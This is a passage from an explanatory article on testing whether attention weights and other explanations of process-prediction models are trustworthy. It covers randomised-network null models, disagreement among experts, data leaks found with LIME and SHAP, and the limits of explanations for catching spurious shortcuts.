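The numerator is one plus the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The score could be the share of prefixes whose top event is on the expert's list. If three of 100 untrained networks score at least as high as the trained predictor, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough for $\hat p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because its smallest possible value is then 1/21.

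Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. They used the language models BERT and Pythia-160m, and 100 randomised versions of each. In Pythia, they randomised only the layers above the initial word vectors.

| Information | Model | Against a simple baseline | Against the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
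| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Much better, even before the first layer | Clearly better by the final layers |

The test shows that probes can find much of the information about sentiment in the words of the review without any help from training, so beating guessing at every layer doesn't show that every layer of BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still know something about it, as the later layers did better than the random ones, though not significantly. Méloux and colleagues say the same about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the word vectors alone. The results for places separate the contributions of words and training more clearly. The initial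 word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to 38% after the vectors passed through random layers and rose slightly in the trained model.

None of these experiments involves attention weights, so we can't learn from them how often an untrained process transformer would match the known process. None of the process studies discussed so far reports that rate either.

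In the revised version of November 2026, Méloux and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that many of the improvements proposed so far, such as comparing probes with random baselines, are already statistical remedies, so better methods are not clearly an alternative to statistics. They add that judging explanations purely by their usefulness does not avoid the problem, because a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model. They exempt exploratory work, which would cover an analyst who uses attention weights only to decide what to test next.

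Other experiments also found high scores for untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features. An automated procedure describes the features and scores how well the descriptions fit. In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones, so the likelihood ratio for a good score is close to 1. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated procedure.

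Training can make a match worse. *ConwayNet* (2026) measured how strongly explanations of image classifiers focus on the object in the picture. For an ordinary network, the score fell from 1.09 before training to 0.47 afterwards. Treating that focus as a sign of learning would therefore have favoured the untrained network, which could not yet classify anything. In a modified network where neighbouring units inhibit one another, the score was 0.89 before training and rose afterwards.

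### A check that an unsound predictor could fail

A stronger check sets a written standard before anyone looks at the attention weights. An expert lists the relevant events for each decision point, and the researcher decides which layers and heads to use, how to combine them and what counts as a match. The researcher then scores every prefix in the test set, including those where the prediction was wrong. The researcher should also break down the results by how far back the relevant event lies, so that thousands of easy matches on the latest event don't hide failures elsewhere.

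Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) partly address this question in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They trained a transformer to imitate a program that simulates nuclear power plant accidents over 72 hours. They illustrate its attention with the accident it predicted best, which would be weak evidence alone, but they also check their general claims on a sample of 42 accidents not used for training.

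The self-attention mostly followed recency. The latest time step had the largest weight 95% of the time in the median accident and more than 90% of the time in all 42. In the final attention layer, which combines the time steps just before the output, weights tended to be higher when the plant's state was changing quickly. This fits an engineer's expectation that abrupt changes in pressure, temperature or water level matter. The correlation was positive in 38 of the 42 accidents (90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 96%). The median correlation was only 0.27, so a single well-chosen plot could have made the relationship look much stronger than it was.

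Jeong and colleagues call this descriptive evidence, not proof of a mechanism. Their statistical test compares 38 out of 42 with the 50% expected if positive and negative correlations were equally likely. In the main text, they report no comparison with an untrained network, whose rate might be well above 50%. When the plant's state changes abruptly, the time steps being compared differ more from one another, so even a network with random parameters may weight them less equally.

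The paper also mentions that in the accident the model predicted worst, the final attention layer gave no weight to the safety action that took the plant outside the range of the training data. One would hope to see this kind of mismatch when a model fails. Comparing the correlation to the prediction error in each of the 42 accidents would show whether such a mismatch is typical of poor predictions.

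Untrained networks are only one possible comparison, and each null model excludes a different explanation of a match:

| Null model | What it shares with the predictor | What a higher match rate than the null model's excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Architecture and input | The match comes from the design alone |
| Networks trained on a log with shuffled next steps | Architecture, input and training method | Any training on these prefixes would produce the match |
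| A rule that always picks the latest event | A preference for recent events | The match is only recency |
| Networks that memorised the real log | Architecture and most of the accuracy | Any accurate predictor would match as often |

*PhysSAE* (2026) sets up such a comparison for networks that solve equations in physics. Its null models include five untrained networks and others trained on different equations, and a trained network has to exceed the 95th percentile of their scores. The paper rejects shuffling as a null model because its quantities vary smoothly in space and time, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every quantity passed easily. A fully shuffled event log could be too easy to beat for the same reason. If A_SUBMITTED can occur anywhere in a case, almost any network trained on real cases will score well by comparison. Keeping the prefixes intact and shuffling only the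 next steps is a harder test.

A null model can also score too high to be useful. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) includes an analysis of a language model in which random directions scored as high as 0.995 on a scale that ends at 1, so nothing could score much higher. If untrained networks match a process 98% of the time, a sound predictor can't do noticeably better, and failing to do so isn't evidence against it. The researcher then needs a shorter list or harder decision points.

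The uncertainty in a match rate should be calculated over cases, not prefixes. A case with 20 events supplies 19 overlapping prefixes, and treating them as independent observations would make the interval much too narrow.

If a trained predictor's attention matches the process flow better than that of untrained networks, training contributed to the match. Unsound predictors are trained too, so this comparison doesn't show that the predictor is sound. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires match rates for sound predictors and for accurate but unsound ones, and researchers can measure both using simulated processes. The LSTMs that reproduced known sequences but not a withheld one were unsound, and a researcher could train similar networks with attention.

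Suppose someone trains 50 networks that pass the test on withheld sequences and 50 that fail it, then runs the written check on all of them. If 45 of the sound networks (90%) and 40 of the unsound ones (80%) reach the required match rate, a match raises the probability that a network is sound from 50% to 53%. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the 95% intervals are 79% to 96% for the sound networks and 67% to 89% for the unsound ones, so the true percentages could be equal.

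A researcher can deliberately train an unsound predictor on a real log. For example, they could add to the loan log an invented employee code that reveals the next step in the training cases but is random in the test cases. A network that relies on the code will fail on the test cases, and the researcher can then check whether its attention weights on past events still match the process. *Position* (2026) recommends tests of this kind, in which the supposed mechanism stays intact and the competing shortcut stops working. The resulting match rate would apply only to that flaw, and networks with other flaws might match more or less often.

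## Whether the known process is the right standard, and what a mismatch shows

Every match rate in the previous section depends on a list of the events that ought to matter, which researchers take from a documented procedure, a process map or an expert. If that list is wrong, as it can be, the check can fail a sound predictor or pass an unsound one.

*Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results* (Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and Reichert, 2022) distinguishes the normative model of a process, which sets out how people should do the work, from the descriptive model of how they do it. A documented procedure is normative, but a predictor learns from a log of what people did. Where staff regularly depart from the procedure, an accurate predictor has to depart from it too. Changes to the procedure also cause mismatches. If a bank drops its second follow-up call and updates the manual, a predictor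 trained on last year's cases will not match the new manual, although it learned the old process correctly.

### Permitted steps and likely steps

The predictor also has to identify which step will come next, and a procedure only sets out which steps may.

The claims process at UWV, the Dutch agency for unemployment and disability benefits, shows the difference. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) studies this process. Staff can block a claim for several reasons, and they have to reject it if the reason is that the client is ineligible. A predictor of rejections should rely on that block, so here the procedure provides a good list of relevant events. But clients may also object after receiving a payment, and the procedure doesn't indicate which clients will. An expert might well name the payment as the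 relevant event, but every client at that point has received one, so, like O_SENT during the follow-up calls, it can't distinguish the clients who will object from those who won't.

Researchers usually run the check at decision points, where the procedure often leaves the choice open. The check is therefore least informative in many of the places where they use it. Heavy attention to the client's age or the size of the payment would count as a mismatch there, even if that attribute were the best available basis for a prediction.

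### An expert's account and a map of the same process

The UWV log contains 144,046 cases, 16 activities and about 1.3 million events. Norouzifar and colleagues asked an expert to describe the process without looking at a diagram. The expert listed three kinds of block, each with a matching step to unblock the claim. OpenAI's language model o3 compared this description with the activities in the log and generated questions about the differences. One difference was that the log had no activity called Unblock Claim 2. The expert replied that the step did not exist and that the description had been inaccurate.

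Without that question, a researcher might have concluded that staff performed the step but didn't record it. Either way, no predictor could match a list that included Unblock Claim 2, because a network can't put weight on an event that never appears in its input.

The questions also led to less obvious corrections. Staff may correct a claim several times before they unblock it, and a claim blocked for missing bank details may stay blocked until the case ends. The expert mentioned other rules only after seeing a faulty diagram. One was that a client can withdraw a claim only once. Another, which came up in a further round, was that a payment must follow Unblock Claim 3. All of these rules concern which steps can follow which. An expert would probably find it harder to say which past events best predict the next step, since few people have ever had to work that out.

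A process map avoids some of these problems because software draws it from what staff recorded. But the UWV map drawn from the log alone also had errors. It allowed the first kind of block on claims that staff later rejected, although the expert said that only accepted claims can have it, and it allowed objections before any payment. After Norouzifar and colleagues added the expert's rules, the map still allowed a claim to be unblocked when nobody had blocked it, because the algorithm can miss dependencies between distant steps. A predictor that had learned such a dependency would not match the map.

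A map drawn from the training log is also not independent of the predictor. For example, a map of the loan log can show an arrow between A_CANCELLED and O_CANCELLED, so a predictor that relied on the leak between them would match the map. Drawing the map from later cases would remove coincidences that don't recur, but probably not a quirk in the bank's software.

### How closely experts agree

If experts disagree about which events matter, a predictor can't match all the experts. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues measured this for security alerts instead of business processes in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025). They studied DeepCASE, which helps analysts sort alerts about suspicious network traffic. A recurrent network with attention learns to predict each alert from earlier alerts about the same computer. The system then groups alerts with similar attention and similar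 preceding events, and an analyst labels each group as an incident or a false alarm.

The data came from an educational institution and covered about 24.5 million alerts over five weeks. None of them belonged to a real incident, so the researchers used a version with ten replayed attacks, which had triggered 616 alerts. For these, an expert rated the relevance of each preceding event from 0 to 1. A second expert independently rated a random 11% of the same cases. Teuwen and colleagues compared the ratings and the attention by cosine similarity:

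$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If none of the numbers are negative, the result ranges from 0, when the two lists share no relevant events, to 1, when their proportions are identical.

| Comparison | Identical | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | About 40% | Over 60% above 0.8 | About 20% below 0.4 |
| Expert 1 and DeepCASE, unfiltered data | About 25% | About 50% at 0.75 or more | About 30% at 0.25 or less |

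The model's choices matched the first expert's somewhat less often than the second expert's did. Teuwen and colleagues consider the two levels of agreement about equal and therefore draw no strong conclusion about whether DeepCASE's explanations are correct. Their caution seems right. Two people from the same security centre chose largely different events in roughly one comparison in five, so a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence against a model. The experts found the task hardest when none of the preceding events seemed relevant, a judgement that attention weights can't represent if they have to sum to one.

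High similarity is also easier to reach than it may seem. In the three-event loan example, suppose an expert rates A_PREACCEPTED at 0, O_SENT at 1 and the previous call at 0.5. The network's weights have a similarity of 0.99 with these ratings, although O_SENT lowered the probability of the predicted step. Equal weights would score 0.77. The alert sequences were usually longer than three events, so a high score is less likely by chance. But DeepCASE combines its weights with the types of the preceding alerts, so a sequence with only one type would presumably give perfect agreement regardless of the weights. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the agreement arises this way.

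The system's performance is another reason for caution. On the unfiltered data, it left 99.2% of the incident alerts unclassified, for an analyst to deal with, even though about half of its attention vectors were close to the expert's. Teuwen and colleagues then removed the alerts from noisy detection rules, as security centres commonly do. On the most heavily filtered data, the system flagged 71.7% of the incident alerts correctly, and its attention was usually closer to the expert's. Agreement and performance can therefore improve together, but the system also failed almost completely while agreeing fairly well with the expert. This may be because the attention belongs to the network that predicts the next alert, whereas the failure occurred when the system classified alerts as incidents.

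### What a mismatch can mean

When the heaviest weights fall on unexpected events, the model may be flawed. But the weights may also be unfaithful, the procedure may be out of date, or the model may have found a real regularity that nobody had written down. The weights look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes further tests:

| Meaning of the mismatch | Does changing the weighted item change the prediction? | Does the pattern hold in later cases? | How do recent cases compare with the procedure? |
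|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | No, or much less than the weight implies | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Flawed model | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Outdated procedure | Yes | Yes | They break a written rule |
| Unrecorded regularity | Yes | Yes | They follow the rules, which leave the choice open |

Suppose a loan predictor puts most of its attention weight on the code of the employee who sent the offer, and predicts that the customer will reply. The researcher first changes only the code, replacing it with those of other employees. If the prediction stays the same, the weight was misleading. The researcher should also change the events that the expert expected to matter, because a prediction can depend on an event with a low weight. The method of Yaacov and colleagues, which compares a case with realistic alternatives, could help here. It works with any type of model, so its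 results don't depend on the attention weights they are meant to check.

If the code does matter, the next step is to look at later cases. In the training log, perhaps nine of this employee's ten offers received a reply, compared with half of all offers. That could easily be luck. The chance of nine or more replies out of ten is about 1% for any one employee, but in a bank with 60 such employees, the chance that at least one will have a record that good is 48%. If the employee's next 40 offers do no better than average, the predictor learned a coincidence. If they do much better, perhaps because this employee handles returning customers, the procedure is incomplete and the predictor is right.

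Neither test would catch leaked information, because changing a leaked value still changes the prediction, and later cases contain the same leak. The researcher also has to check whether each influential value would be known when the prediction is made.

Several of these meanings can apply at once. Elkhawaga and colleagues compared explanations with the characteristics of the data and with the inputs that proved important when they queried the models. Across 29 event logs and two ways of preparing them, they found both agreements and inconsistencies. An explanation can therefore differ from the model's behaviour and from what the data would lead one to expect, even before anyone compares it with a procedure.

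### Faults found through explanations

Some mismatches have exposed serious faults. *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics* (Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira, 2019) used LIME and XGBoost's own feature importance scores to examine XGBoost predictors that had done well in published benchmarks.

One predictor forecast with high accuracy whether a particular step would eventually occur in applications for building permits. Its most important features included the occurrence of that same step. Two other important features were a step that came after it in 68% of cases and a step that occurred at the same time in 50%. The predictor's input therefore contained the answer. Its accuracy had not revealed this, but anyone who knew the order of the steps could see it from the list of important features.

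The same study found a subtler fault in a predictor of loan acceptance. The predictor's six most important activities, including O_SENT_BACK and A_APPROVED, occurred only in cases with at least 14 events. For a case with five events, it correctly forecast acceptance, but LIME showed that the forecast rested partly on the absence of A_CANCELLED. Although the bank doesn't accept cancelled applications, the absence of a cancellation can't help to tell good applications from bad ones if hardly any case has been cancelled by its fifth event. Sindhgatta and colleagues concluded that the predictor was unsuitable for short prefixes and preferred separate models for each prefix length, even though these were generally less accurate.

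Two of the loan models relied on different employees, and Sindhgatta and colleagues didn't know the process well enough to say which explanation was better. They could recognise the leak without such knowledge because they could see in the log which steps came too late.

Explanations can also guide repairs. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, building on a method they had introduced in 2020 that left the choice of faulty features partly to the user. Their program trains a random forest to predict how cases end and uses SHAP to explain its predictions on a separate set of cases. It then looks for combinations of values that are important in wrong predictions but not in right ones. Each combination $i$ gets the score

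$$M(i) = \frac{|T^{\text{wrong}} \cap T^i|}{|T^{\text{wrong}}|} - \frac{|T^{\text{right}} \cap T^i|}{|T^{\text{right}}|}$$

where $T^i$ is the set of cases with that combination, and $T^{\text{wrong}}$ and $T^{\text{right}}$ are the cases that the model predicted wrongly and rightly. If 60% of the wrong predictions but only 5% of the right ones concern silver customers, for example, the score is 0.55. The program replaces the suspect values with random ones in the training cases where they seem to mislead the model, and then trains the model again.

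Rizzi and colleagues first tested this on a simulated insurance process with errors they had planted in the training data. In one version, the correct label was positive for gold customers under 60, but the training labels were also positive for silver customers. The program identified silver customers as the source of the errors, and retraining raised the F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, from 0.76 to 0.96. With two other planted errors, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.75 and from 0.59 to 0.70.

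They then combined seven prediction tasks on real logs with three ways of encoding the cases, which gave 21 models. When the program kept the three highest-scoring combinations in each group, 19 models improved and two stayed the same, with a median gain of 0.06. When it kept five, two models got slightly worse, and the same number did when it kept ten.

The largest gain, from 0.43 to 0.97 on a log of building permits, is somewhat suspect because about 80% of the cases in that log have the same outcome, and a model that always predicted that outcome would score about 0.44. The original model may have learned almost nothing, in which case there was no wrong pattern to remove. The score was again 0.43 with five combinations and 0.97 with ten, which looks more like unstable training than steady repair. Shuffling the same number of randomly chosen features and retraining would show how much of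 the improvement came from the explanations.

The method compares wrong predictions with right ones, rather than explanations with a known process, so it needs correctly labelled cases. If silver customers had been mislabelled in those cases too, the model's predictions about them would have appeared correct.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Finding faults is harder than these successes may suggest. The permit predictor's leaking feature was listed by name, and Rizzi and colleagues planted errors that their encodings could express. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when users don't know what to look for.

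They trained image classifiers on pictures in which one class carried an artificial mark: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the mark, they added it to pictures of other classes. They counted a model as flawed if it assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the marked class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every mark and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and examined pictures that contained it, heat maps from the flawed models usually highlighted it. On X-rays used to estimate bone age, the similarity of these maps to a perfect explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same explanation, so a user could easily suspect a sound model of relying on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

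Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them had been warned about possible artificial marks. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
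| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model, though heat maps and named concepts moved them from "probably" recommending it to undecided. Only people who had been warned and were shown how important each named concept was to the model tended to reject it.

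*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It introduces a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types may be effective. But even if the explanations of flawed and sound models differ measurably, a bank usually has only one model, so someone has to notice a flaw without a sound model for comparison.

Both studies concern general methods of explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues tested only images. Some shortcuts may be easier to spot in event logs, because an employee's code has its own column and an expert can see the column's name beside the weight. Other shortcuts, such as a memorised order of activities, have no column of their own. A memorised order is spread over the whole prefix, as a blur is spread over a background, and the weights on its events could look sensible.

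### Detecting faults and certifying their absence

The check is better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none. To help find faults, it only has to raise suspicions that other tests can settle, and a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. To certify a predictor, it would have to expose faults that nobody suspects, and people in the experiment with dog breeds mostly failed to reject models with such faults. A missed fault also does more harm than a false alarm, because a reassuring explanation tends to increase trust and may end the investigation. When most unsound predictors also match the known process, a mismatch changes the odds of soundness much more than a match does.

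However, the faults described here were found with LIME, SHAP and feature importance, not attention weights. The nearest example for attention is the heavy weight on resource 112 in the loan log. Wickramanayake and colleagues traced it to a pattern in the data but did not test whether the model would fail if that code changed. It is still unknown whether testing the events where attention mismatches the known process reveals real faults more often than testing events chosen at random. A researcher could find out by planting shortcuts in half of a set of predictors and giving analysts a fixed number of tests to find them, with and without the attention weights.

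Using the check to find faults also makes later matches less informative. A developer who retrains a predictor until its attention weights match the known process has selected it for passing the check, so a match in the final version is weaker evidence than the same match in a first attempt. The developer would need to judge the repaired predictor by a test not used in the repairs, such as its accuracy on sequences withheld from the start.
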